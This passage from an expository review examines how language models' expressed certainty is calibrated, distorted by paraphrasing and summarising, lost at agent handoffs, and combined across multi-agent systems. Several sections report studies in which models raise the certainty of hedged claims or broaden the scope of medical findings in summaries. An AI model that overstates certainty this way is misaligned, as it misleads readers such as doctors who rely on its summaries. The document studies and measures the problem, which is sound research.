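Even if a model has had confidence training, getting realistic confidence figures for a new kind of task therefore still requires answers from that task that have been marked right or wrong. A few hundred are enough to fit a Platt function, which in Shen's tests reduced ECE to between 0.015 and 0.116 on new questions from the same set. Training can improve how well the stated confidences rank the answers, and recalibration can then correct their level, so the two can be combined.

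## What rewriting and summarising do to expressed certainty

Rephrasing or shortening a sentence can make it claim more than it originally did. Suppose a medical paper says: "In this sample of adults over 60, the drug may reduce the risk of stroke, although the trial lasted only six months." A model that rewrites this invented sentence can lose three different things:

| Loss | Rewrite |
|---|---|
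| Hedge | In this sample of adults over 60, the drug reduces the risk of stroke, although the trial lasted only six months. |
| Scope qualifier | The drug may reduce the risk of stroke, although the trial lasted only six months. |
| Caveat | In this sample of adults over 60, the drug may reduce the risk of stroke. |

Dropping "may" from a claim makes it sound more certain. This is an example of certainty distortion, in which a rewrite meant to preserve a claim's meaning changes how certain it sounds. Dropping the scope qualifier "in this sample of adults over 60" keeps the hedge but extends the claim to everyone. Omitting the caveat about how short the trial was leaves the sentence accurate but incomplete.

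The main studies of these losses use text written by people, such as journal abstracts, X-ray reports and news articles, so they show what happens to the author's certainty, not to a model's confidence in its own answer.

### Counting hedges

The simplest way to look for lost hedges is to count them before and after summarising. *Aligning Uncertainty* (Kolagar and Zarcone, 2024) did this for GPT-4's summaries of 150 articles from an education news site and a self-help blog. Expressions of uncertainty were more frequent in the summaries, at about 2.7 per 100 words compared with about 1.5 in the articles. The total fell from 1,425 in the articles to 632 in the summaries, but the summaries were less than a quarter as long.

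Counting hedges also can't show whether each one is still attached to the right claim, so Kolagar and Zarcone matched each hedge in a summary to the most similar passage in the article. They found the same type of uncertainty there in 67% of cases. The rest may be hedges that GPT-4 added or moved, or mistakes in the matching. Labelling errors are also likely, because GPT-4 did the labelling too, and only about 80% of its labels were right when linguists checked two further articles. The paper's recall of 0.49 doesn't mean that half of the hedges disappeared, because the calculation also counts a hedge as missing when a summary merges it with another from the same passage.

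Overall counts can also hide a change of style. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026) used a small older model, Qwen2 7B, to summarise transcripts of 74 Japanese medical videos. Conversational hedges such as "kind of" and "I feel that" fell from roughly 5% of words to 0.9%, while formal ones such as "probably" became slightly more common. Words that express certainty also became rarer, so the summaries weren't simply more assertive. Much of the change is to be expected when speech becomes written prose.

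The summaries made misinformation harder to detect. Another model missed only one of 64 misleading videos when it read the full transcripts, but 32 when it read the summaries. It also correctly accepted eight of the ten sound videos from their summaries, compared with four from the full transcripts, so it was less likely to call any video misleading when it read a summary. Wake and colleagues don't show that missing hedges caused the errors, and emotional and social language was also rarer in the summaries.

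### Comparing each source with its rewrite

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, compared the certainty of each source text directly with that of its rewrite. They had first tried existing classifiers that score one text at a time. One of these gave a sentence with "suggested" a certainty of 0.997 and a version with "strongly support" 0.999, so it barely registered the change. Their own method uses a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, as a judge:

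1. The judge sees the source and the rewrite as Text A and Text B, with nothing to show which is which.
2. It describes the signs of certainty in each text, then chooses one of five verdicts, from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle.
3. It makes the comparison again with the texts in the opposite order.
4. If both verdicts favour the same text, the weaker verdict counts. If they favour different texts, the pair counts as unchanged.

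The distortion rate is the share of rewrites that the judge finds more certain or less certain than the source, however small the difference.

To check the judge, Belem and colleagues asked 129 people to compare 240 of the pairs, with 20 pairs per person. The participants agreed only weakly with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The judge's verdicts had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average human verdict, while a typical participant's verdicts had a correlation of 0.34 with the average of the others. By this measure, the judge is at least as good as one human reader, though a single reader isn't very reliable on this task.

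A correlation shows that the judge ranks pairs somewhat as people do, but not that it reports a difference as often as they would. In an early trial with three verdicts instead of five, the judge correctly labelled 99 of 100 deliberately weakened sentences and 91 of 100 strengthened ones, but it also reported a change in 13 of 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain. A measured distortion rate of 10% or 15% might therefore be mostly false alarms.

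The rate also depends on how large a change has to be to count. When models rewrote scientific findings as news, the judge found some change in 44% to 75% of rewrites, depending on the model, but a clear change in only 4% to 16%. Comparisons between models and tasks are therefore more informative than any single rate.

### Single sentences from papers and X-ray reports

Belem and colleagues tested five models on 397 findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they sounded uncertain. The models paraphrased both sets, rewrote the findings for *The New York Times*, and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients. The table shows the percentage of rewrites in which certainty changed.

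| Model | Findings, paraphrased | Findings, as news | X-ray sentences, paraphrased | X-ray sentences, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

News rewriting changed certainty most often, probably partly because of the style of science journalism. In one source sentence, studies "provide evidence" for a way to regrow tissue after an amputation. GPT-5.4 nano kept that phrase, while Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that scientists "have discovered" it.

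Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. For scientific findings, Haiku, Gemini and Qwen raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, while GPT-5.4 nano and Llama did both about equally often. For the X-ray sentences, every model except Llama raised it 1.5 to 3 times as often.

A heavily hedged sentence has more room to gain certainty than a plain assertion, so the mix of source sentences affects this ratio. Belem and colleagues therefore ranked the sources by certainty and compared the lowest quarter with the highest. Four of the five models strengthened 50% to 75% of the least certain scientific findings and weakened 20% to 50% of the most certain. If these models had only moved every sentence towards a middling level of certainty, the two shares should have been closer.

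Shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain than the source, perhaps because models save words by cutting hedges. But length doesn't explain everything, since several models still raised certainty in about 45% to 55% of news rewrites that were within one word of the source's length.

Agreement with a claim doesn't seem to be why the models strengthen it. When Belem and colleagues asked the models for their own view of each scientific finding, the answers were almost unrelated to the change in certainty (rank correlation of about −0.1).

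### Larger models

The five models in the main experiment are mostly small, cheap versions, so Belem and colleagues also tested larger models from three of the families. The table shows the percentage of rewrites in which each model raised or lowered certainty when it rewrote scientific findings as news and when it paraphrased X-ray sentences.

| Model | News: raised | News: lowered | X-ray: raised | X-ray: lowered |
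|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2 | 21.1 | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1 | 24.4 | 9.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6 | 25.2 | 19.9 | 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 26.7 | 11.4 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6 | 26.7 | 14.8 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

Belem and colleagues correctly emphasise that even the largest models often change certainty, but the direction of the change can differ between small and large models. When GPT-5.4 wrote news sentences, it lowered certainty about twice as often as it raised it, and Sonnet 4.6 also lowered certainty more often than it raised it on X-ray sentences. In the news task, the larger Claude models raised certainty less often than the smaller ones, though Gemini 3.5 Flash showed no such improvement over Gemini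 3.1 Flash-Lite. The claim that language models generally inflate certainty therefore fits the small models better than the large ones.

The judge belongs to the GPT-5.4 family and might be biased towards other models in it. An older classifier unrelated to these models gave lower rates overall, but it also rated GPT-5.4 mini's news sentences as lowering certainty more often than raising it. The experiments ran between March and May 2026, so they don't include the leading models released since then.

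### Repeated paraphrasing

A text may go through several rewrites before anyone reads it. Belem and colleagues had each of the five original models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase its own paraphrase, for five rounds in all. They compared every version with the original.

With scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first round. With X-ray sentences, increases in certainty kept accumulating. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one round and 40% after five. Across the models, this share rose by 13 to 20 percentage points over the later rounds. The share of sentences made less certain stayed roughly level, and was below 15% for every model except Llama.

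In one example, a report said there "could be" small collections of fluid around the lungs. The next version said they "may be present", and the one after that said they "are present". The first change is barely noticeable, and someone who compared each version only with the previous one might accept both changes.

The later rounds had less effect than the first. If each round had strengthened 20% of the sentences that were still unchanged, 67% would have become more certain after five rounds. For Haiku, the figure was 40%, so the later rounds added about 5 percentage points each on average. Belem and colleagues suggest that the X-ray sentences may have kept changing because they had about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per 100 words as the scientific findings, which left more to weaken, but the two sets of texts also differ in other ways.

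### Whole abstracts and reports

Single sentences are easy to compare, but people usually ask for summaries of longer texts. Belem and colleagues had the five models paraphrase 500 journal abstracts and summarise each in one sentence. The models also paraphrased and simplified the findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. Rewriting a longer text can drop or merge claims, so the judge first identified what the original and the rewrite had in common, then compared the certainty of those parts.

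Certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the matched claims from abstracts. Increases were 3.1 times as common as decreases for GPT-5.4 nano and 11.3 times as common for Claude Haiku 4.5, with the other models in between. In the X-ray reports, certainty changed in only 2% to 5% of cases, and the ratio of increases to decreases ranged from 0.9 to 4.6. The lower rate is partly expected because most sentences in a full report are plain observations, whereas half of the single X-ray sentences had been chosen for their uncertainty.

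The ratio of 11.3 comes from the less tested version of the judge. Belem and colleagues tried that version on 160 X-ray sentence pairs whose direction of change they knew, but they also used those pairs to improve its instructions. They had no similar set for abstracts, and they describe the results as initial evidence.

These results are also weak evidence about summarising. The published figures combine paraphrases with one-sentence summaries and weight every matched claim equally. A full paraphrase contains many more claims than a single sentence, so paraphrases probably dominate the average. Because the judge compares only claims that appear in both versions, a summary that omits "the trial lasted only six months" can still get a perfect score.

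### An instruction to preserve certainty

Belem and colleagues tested whether a better prompt would reduce distortion of the scientific findings. They added three instructions in turn, telling the models to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate (invent content), and to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, the average distortion rate fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news sentences.

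The certainty instruction mainly affected the direction of the changes. With only the first two instructions, the models raised certainty in 24.6% of paraphrases and lowered it in about 18%. With the certainty instruction added, they raised it in 19.4% and lowered it in 20.7%.

This removes the overall bias, but about 40% of the rewrites still differ in certainty from their source, which matters to a reader who relies on a single claim. Some of these differences may be false alarms by the judge, but if the early trial is a fair guide, false alarms would make up much less than 40% of rewrites. Belem and colleagues didn't test the certainty instruction without the other two, so its separate effect is unknown.

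### Summaries that widen a finding

A summary can keep every "may" and still overstate a finding by broadening its scope. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined how often this happens. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models that are now old, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of these, 4,300 summarised 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and 600 summarised 100 full medical articles.

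Two experts classified the conclusions of each source and summary. They counted a text as generalised if it contained at least one of the following:

- a generic statement, which describes a whole category without a quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective";
- a result in the present tense, where a past-tense result would describe only the people studied;
- a recommendation to act.

A third researcher, who didn't know where the texts came from, classified 100 of them and largely agreed with the experts. The scheme measures scope, not certainty, so "the drug may help patients" counts as generalised despite its hedge. Peters and Chin-Yee note that many of the broader claims contained words such as "may" or "suggests".

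The table shows the percentage of texts with a generalised conclusion for the 100 medical abstracts. The simple prompt was only a request for a summary, and the accuracy prompt added an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
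| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries generalised twice as often as the original abstracts. It broadened the conclusions of 22 abstracts and narrowed those of two, a difference that would almost never occur by chance. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising science because its summaries didn't differ significantly from the abstracts, but that recommendation is too generous for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also conclude that newer models tend to generalise more, but ChatGPT-4.5 did so less than GPT-4 Turbo, and the trend may not have continued after early 2025.

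Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and much worse for DeepSeek. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest this is like telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they haven't tested that explanation. Another possibility is that the accuracy prompt led to longer or more detailed summaries, which have more chances to include a generalised conclusion. One such conclusion is enough for a summary to count as generalised.

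Their advice to use a low temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, may not help to preserve certainty. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. In the experiments by Belem and colleagues, a temperature of 0 increased certainty distortion by 9% to 20%, depending on the model. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so the results don't contradict each other, but one setting can't be assumed to fix both problems.

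### When a summary may generalise

One objection to this research is that a good summary should sometimes generalise. Readers of a medical trial usually want to know what it means for patients now, not only what happened to the participants. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that generalising from evidence is essential to science and that generic statements can make findings easier to understand. They didn't assess whether the evidence justified any of the conclusions.

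They reply that researchers may have limited their conclusions because the evidence didn't support broader ones. If a user asks only for a summary, the model should report the paper's conclusions and leave any further inference to the reader.

A summary can leave out conditions that matter. One abstract reported that either of two doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide, given once a week, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people treated with or without certain other medicines. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for young people with type 2 diabetes. A doctor who read only the summary wouldn't know the dose, the length of the trial or what the drug was compared with.

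The case for calling a summary overgeneralised is weaker when only the tense changes. An abstract stated that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers among adults with obesity, and DeepSeek's summary changed "was" to "is". The study counts this as an overgeneralisation, but many readers would consider it ordinary scientific English.

The headline figures are, in effect, a count of tense changes. For the four oldest models, the paper breaks down the changes under eight combinations of model and prompt. In all eight, the number of summaries that count as overgeneralised is exactly the number that moved from past to present tense. This is probably because generic statements are in the present tense by definition, so any text that contains one also counts as present tense.

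The figures for generic statements alone are better evidence that the models broadened scope. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's summaries introduced a generic statement in 25.5% of cases and removed one in 8.5%. Claude 2's summaries introduced one in 6.5% and removed one in 6%, so it had almost no tendency in either direction.

### Comparison with human writers

People also overstate research findings. According to Belem and colleagues, earlier studies suggest that the media inflate around 30% of scientific findings. Whether models are worse depends on which people they are compared with.

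Peters and Chin-Yee compared models' summaries with short summaries written by experts for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the original articles to contain generalised conclusions. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts'. The paper describes this as nearly five times more likely, which overstates the difference, because odds are the chance of something happening divided by the chance of it not happening. For example, if 30% of the experts' summaries generalised, odds 4.85 times as high would mean that about two thirds of the models' summaries did, a little over twice the share.

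These experts write for other experts and have little reason to exaggerate. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that journalists and university press offices may have more reason to.

Belem and colleagues' judge found a change in certainty in 23.9% of journalists' published sentences about the same scientific findings, compared with 44% to 75% of the models' news sentences. This comparison is rough, because the journalists weren't given the same task and may have known more about the research than one sentence could convey. The selection of sentences probably also favoured the journalists, since the researchers used only findings that earlier raters had closely matched to a news sentence, which would tend to exclude the worst human distortions. A fair comparison would give people and models the same sentences and instructions.

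### Whether a model's own confidence survives

None of these four studies tests whether a model's own stated confidence survives when the model summarises its answers. A figure such as 0.8 might be easier to copy accurately than a hedge, because a number is less likely to be rephrased. It might also be easier to delete, since a summary can read well without it.

When a model expresses its confidence in words, its hedges are at least the same kind of language as those in the human texts, so similar losses seem likely. These losses could be serious, because Liu and Cohan found that whether a hedge is present is often the most reliable part of the signal. The shorter text could partly offset the losses by making readers less confident, as in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues.

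A direct test would have a model answer questions with known answers, state its confidence in each answer, and then summarise its answers. Researchers could count how many stated confidences stayed attached to their original answers, and compare calibration and AUROC before and after summarising. They would also need to record which confidences were lost, since losing a few low ones could do more harm than losing many high ones.

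## How confidence is lost or changed when answers are passed on and combined

Models often pass their answers to other models. In an agent system, one model might turn a user's question into a search query, a second might read the search results, and a third might write the reply. Each step ends in a handoff, where one model or program passes a result to another that will build on it. A handoff can drop the confidence stated with a result. Even when every result keeps its stated confidence, people and programs can combine the numbers into a misleading total.

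### How a near-tie comes to look like a firm decision

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the loss with a choice between three search queries. One model gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, so it strongly prefers the first. Another gives them 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, almost a three-way tie. Both models send the first query, so the search engine receives the same words from each.

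Any confidence that the next model works out from those words alone must also be the same in both cases. If $\pi$ stands for the first model's probabilities and $\Phi(\pi)$ for the query it sends, then for every function $g$

$$\Phi(\pi_1) = \Phi(\pi_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(\Phi(\pi_1)) = g(\Phi(\pi_2))$$

The next model may detect that a query is badly worded, but it can't recover how close the earlier model's choice was. A new confidence estimate from the next model therefore can't replace the original one.

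This proof covers only the information in the query itself. The next model usually receives the user's question too, which gives some indication of how hard the choice was. A near-tie also won't always produce the same wording as a firm decision. The proof shows that doubt can disappear completely at a handoff, but not how much is usually lost.

Shi and colleagues use the term "confidence laundering" for output that hides how uncertain the decision behind it was. A complete command looks ready to run, a filled-in data field looks checked, and a fluent answer looks reasoned. In one of their invented examples, a user asks where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The search results name two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. The note passed to the next model mentions only Zimmer and his birth in Germany, with no indication that the question was ambiguous.

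### Experiments with an uncertainty signal

Shi and colleagues tested several language models and found that each was less overconfident when given an uncertainty signal from the previous step. They don't describe the task, the signal or the measure of overconfidence, so the result is hard to judge. The signal might make a model less confident in every answer. If the model was too confident before, that would reduce its overconfidence even if the signal didn't distinguish the answers that were likely to be wrong.

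They describe a second experiment in detail:

1. Qwen-1.5B, a small model, answered questions from HotpotQA with the help of a web search. It did this 20 times for each question.
2. The researchers grouped the 20 answers by meaning and labelled a question "high uncertainty" if the answers were widely spread.
3. A separate predictor received the model's answer, in most conditions with some further information, and tried to tell which questions had that label.

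| What the predictor received | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 0.703 |
| Answer and a score | 0.667 | 0.767 |
| Answer and a description of the doubts | 0.785 | 0.792 |
| Answer and the model's activations | 0.874 | 0.893 |

The answer alone conveyed some of the uncertainty. Adding a score helped a little, a description in words helped much more, and the activations helped most.

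The labels record only whether Qwen-1.5B would have answered differently on another attempt, not whether its answers were right. The accuracy column is also less impressive than it looks. Shi and colleagues classed 79% of a set of 600 questions as high uncertainty under a strict definition. If the predictor was tested on the same mix, it could have reached an accuracy of 0.79 by always choosing "high", which is better than the score's accuracy and about the same as the description's.

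### Whether a single number is enough

Shi and colleagues argue that passing on a single confidence number is not enough. From a confidence of 0.6, the next model can tell that an answer is risky, but not why. If the user's question was ambiguous, the system should ask for clarification. If the search found little, it should search again, and if the sources conflict, it should check them. Shi and colleagues propose attaching part of the model's activations to each result, because these may preserve more of the original uncertainty than a number or a sentence can.

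Their experiment can't settle the matter, because it assigned each label by applying a cut-off to a single number, the spread of the 20 answers. Passing on that number would have given an AUROC of 1, so the AUROC of 0.667 shows only that the score they used was poor. The argument that different doubts need different responses is more convincing, but the experiment used the predictor only to sort questions, not to choose what to do next.

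The paper is mainly a position paper, and its detailed results come from one small model, Qwen-1.5B, which Shi and colleagues chose partly because a stronger model might give the same answer nearly every time. They also accept that activations are hard to interpret, that many commercial models don't expose them, and that scores and explanations remain useful when the risk is simple. Someone reading a summary can use a number with a short reason, but not activations.

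### A number attached to the wrong claim

A confidence that is passed on unchanged can still mislead if the claim attached to it changes. Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.8 that the Suez Canal opened in 1869, and another program stores the 0.8 with the sentence "The canal opened in 1869 after ten years of work." The 0.8 now seems to cover the length of the construction work too, which the first model never assessed.

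*Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls one form of this problem "structural flattening". A system may store uncertainty in a structure such as a graph, where each value belongs to a particular fact or link. If the next program takes the value without the structure, nobody can tell which fact or link it applies to. A claim record is meant to prevent this by keeping a claim together with its confidence and what that confidence refers to.

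A score's purpose can also change. Xia and colleagues warn that a score intended for ranking answers may later be used to decide whether the system acts without human review. A score that ranks answers well may be too poorly calibrated for that decision. Similarly, a checking model's score for one step of an argument may later be mistaken for a score of the whole answer. Testing calibration only where the score is first produced would miss all of these errors.

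Their survey classifies these failures but doesn't measure how often they occur. It also describes a conflict between detail and convenience. Almost any program can accept a single number, but the next program may be unable to read a more detailed record of uncertainty.

### The cost of passing on detail

Detail also takes up space. If each of ten steps writes a 100-token note about its doubts and reads all the earlier notes, the steps write 1,000 tokens in total but read 4,500. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the laundering paper by largely the same group, tries to avoid this growth in reading.

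One method keeps a short list of candidate answers, each with a probability and a compressed record of the model's activations. When new evidence arrives, a small trained network revises the probabilities, so the model doesn't have to write out its uncertainty or work through the whole question again.

Shi and colleagues compared LProp with four other ways of carrying uncertainty through a series of steps. SAUP weights each step's uncertainty according to the situation, and TRACER emphasizes the riskiest episodes. UProp samples alternative decisions to separate new uncertainty from inherited uncertainty. AUQ keeps confidences and explanations in a text memory and makes the model reconsider when necessary. They tested Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B on four sets of questions, and LProp used the fewest tokens in all eight combinations. On average, it used 61% fewer than AUQ and 71% fewer than UProp.

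These savings don't translate directly into saved time or memory, because extracting and storing activations uses both. LProp also requires access to the model's activations and training on questions with known answers. Its trained parts work with only one model, so Mistral couldn't use an activation record from Qwen. A written confidence takes more tokens than LProp's record if it includes an explanation, but any model can read it.

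### Several findings in one sentence

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model reports five findings, each with a confidence of 0.8, and a summary joins them into one sentence with a stated confidence of 80%. That figure is right for each finding, but the joined sentence is true only if all five findings are true. If they are independent, the probability of that is $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$.

Findings in the same summary are rarely independent, since they may come from the same document or the same chain of reasoning. Without any information about how they depend on each other, all that follows from their individual probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ is

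$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i - (n-1)\Big) \;\le\; P(\text{all true}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i$$

If five findings each have a 0.8 chance of being true, the chance that all five are true can be anywhere from 0 to 0.8. Each finding is false in 20% of cases. If those cases never overlap, they add up to 100%, so exactly one finding is always false and the chance that all five are true is 0. If they overlap completely, the findings are either all true or all false, and the chance that all five are true is 0.8.

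| How the five findings are related | Chance that all are true |
|---|---|
| Exactly one is always false | 0% |
| Independent | 33% |
| All rely on a document with a 90% chance of being sound | 50% |
| All true or all false together | 80% |

The third row assumes that every finding is false if the document is unsound. If it is sound, each finding has an 89% chance of being true, independently of the others, which keeps the overall chance for each at 80%. The chance that all five are true is then $0.9 \times 0.889^5$, or about 50%.

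If a summary combines five findings that each have an 80% chance of being right, it can accurately say "about 80% of these findings should be right", because the expected number of true findings is four however they are related. "Most of these findings are right" has a 94% chance of being true if the findings are independent, and at least a 67% chance if they are not.

Overconfidence grows when claims are combined. If findings stated at 0.8 confidence are right 70% of the time, the chance that five independent ones are all true is 17%, about half the 33% implied by the stated confidence. Very high confidences are safer to combine, provided they are calibrated. Five findings at 0.96 then have at least an 80% chance of all being true, however they depend on each other.

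### What an average hides

Four findings at 0.95 and one at 0.20 have an average confidence of 0.80, the same as five findings at 0.80. A sentence that joins the four strong findings and the weak one has at most a 20% chance of being true, because it includes the weak one, and a 16% chance if the findings are independent. A reader who sees only the average can't tell the two sets apart, although in the first set, checking the weak finding would resolve most of the doubt.

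If a summary combines several claims but has room for only one confidence number, the lowest is more useful than the average because it is an upper limit on confidence in all of them together. It may still be far too high, as with the five independent findings at 0.80.

### Listing only the most confident answers

A summary may instead leave out the doubtful answers and keep the most confident ones. This works well if the model is calibrated at every level of confidence. If it isn't, the summary tends to keep answers whose confidence is too high.

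If a model's answers each have a 70% chance of being right, but it states 50%, 70% or 90% confidence at random, its average confidence is 70% and it is not overconfident overall. But in a list of only the answers it gave with 90% confidence, about 70% will be right, so the stated confidence is 20 percentage points too high.

The same thing happens to a lesser degree when confidence is partly informative. In the noisy-signal explanation of the hard-easy effect, a sensible model pulls its impression of each question towards the average chance of being right, $\bar q$. If it states the raw impression $c$ instead, its overconfidence among answers with that confidence is

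$$(1-b)(c - \bar q)$$

where $b$ is 1 for a signal without noise and close to 0 for a very noisy one. With $b = 0.5$ and an average of 0.7, answers stated at 0.9 are right 80% of the time. A list of the answers to which Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 in Dai and Wang's tests would be overconfident in the same way.

Selecting the most confident answers across models can be worse, because it favors models that overstate their confidence. If two models are each right 70% of the time, but one always states 0.9 and the other always states 0.7, a list of the most confident answers will contain only the first model's answers.

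### Risk inherited from earlier steps

The rule for joined claims also applies to a chain of steps in which each result depends on the previous one. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, use it to estimate the risk of error in systems of several agents. Let $u$ be the chance that an agent makes a new mistake, $r_p$ the risk that an earlier result $p$ is wrong, and $\alpha_p$ the chance that the agent accepts $p$ if it is wrong. The agent's total risk is

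$$r = 1 - (1-u)\prod_p (1 - \alpha_p r_p)$$

This assumes that new mistakes and inherited mistakes are all independent. In practice, each agent reports how much it accepted each input, and the formula uses that report as $\alpha_p$.

In an example from Liu and colleagues, three agents work out how many hours each of four painters spent on a job. A fourth agent writes the final answer and states an uncertainty of 0.10, which is a confidence of 0.90.

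| Earlier agent | Its answer | Risk | Acceptance | Chance that it passes on no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 47.25 hours | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Science | 47.25 hours | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Code | 189 hours (right) | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.985 |

The total risk is $1 - 0.90 \times 0.82 \times 0.73 \times 0.985 = 0.469$, so the confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.53. The final answer was wrong because the fourth agent followed the two agents that had unnecessarily divided by four.

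Those two agents made the same mistake, so their errors don't look independent. If the maths agent were wrong only when the science agent was also wrong, and the fourth agent accepted or rejected both together, the total risk would be about 0.35. The choice of assumption changes the final confidence by 12 points, even though the stated numbers are the same.

The formula nevertheless improves the ranking of answers. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B on mathematics, medical questions and programming, in three arrangements of four agents. When the formula started from stated uncertainty, the AUROC of the final answers rose in all 27 combinations, from an average of 0.586 to 0.653. Most of the benefit seems to come from simply including the earlier risks, since Qwen3-8B's AUROC usually fell by less than 0.01 when the researchers assumed that agents fully accepted every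 input.

Their main tests measure only how well the risks rank the answers. A risk of 0.469 is therefore a reason to check an answer before one at 0.2, but there is no evidence that answers with that risk are wrong 47% of the time. The open problems Xia and colleagues list include finding the conditions under which a combined confidence stays calibrated.

### When the next agent corrects a mistake

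Under Liu and colleagues' formula, an agent's total risk can never be lower than the risk of its own new mistakes, so reading another agent's work can only leave the risk unchanged or increase it. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) object in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that an agent may also correct an earlier error, or replace a right answer with a wrong one.

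The method analyzes the exchange between two agents, a sender and a receiver, after the receiver has answered. From exchanges with known outcomes, it learns one adjustment for when the sender was right and another for when the sender was wrong. It averages the two adjustments, weighted by the sender's estimated risk, and adds the result to the logit of the receiver's risk.

Suppose the receiver's own risk is 0.30 and the sender's is 0.40, and the adjustments to the receiver's log-odds are −1 if the sender was right and +0.5 if it was wrong. The average adjustment is $0.6 \times (-1) + 0.4 \times 0.5 = -0.4$, which lowers the receiver's risk to 0.22.

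Ganguly and colleagues tested this on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using mathematics and medical questions. With stated uncertainty as an input, their method had a higher AUROC for the final answer than Liu and colleagues' formula in 17 of 18 comparisons. Their method had the advantage of training on marked examples, which the formula doesn't need. When the input came from token probabilities instead, the formula did better for the 4B model in the sequential arrangement. For the smallest model, no method that started from stated uncertainty did much better than chance on the medical questions.

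### Several answers to one question

Combining several answers to the same question differs from joining several claims, because agreement between independent answers should raise confidence. Suppose three models independently give the same answer, and each is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions where both answers are equally likely beforehand. Each answer alone has 4 to 1 odds of being right, so together the odds are $4^3 = 64$ to 1, or about 98% confidence.

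Averaging three answers that each have 80% confidence would leave the confidence at 80%. Liu and colleagues' formula would lower it to 51% for an agent that accepts all three answers and adds no risk of its own, because the formula treats each answer as a separate requirement that could fail. Before a program combines confidences from earlier results, it needs information about whether those results are parts of an argument or repeated attempts at one question.

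Confidence-weighted voting gives each model's answer a weight, adds the weights of matching answers, and chooses the answer with the largest total. Under the assumptions above, the best weight is the logit of the confidence, which is the logarithm of the odds, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying odds. One model at 0.95 has a weight of 2.94, which outweighs three models at 0.70 that agree on a different answer and have a combined weight of 2.54. If the program adds the confidences instead, the three models win by 2.10 to 0.95.

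Logit weights depend heavily on good calibration. If the model that states 0.95 is right only 70% of the time, it should get no more weight than the others, and the three models' answer has an 84% chance of being right. Recalibration can therefore change the winner of a vote even when it leaves every model's AUROC unchanged.

### Errors that models share

Models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, and repeated samples from one model are even more likely to. The next table shows how this affects a majority vote of three models, each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions. "Shared" means all three give the same answer, whether right or wrong.

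| Answers | Majority is right | Answer is right when all three agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 78% | 93% |
| Shared on half of the questions | 74% | 76% |
| Always shared | 70% | 70% |

Sharing answers on half of the questions lowers the vote's accuracy by only 4 points but reduces the value of unanimous agreement by 17 points. So a vote can remain a good way to choose an answer even as the agreement behind it becomes a very misleading measure of confidence.

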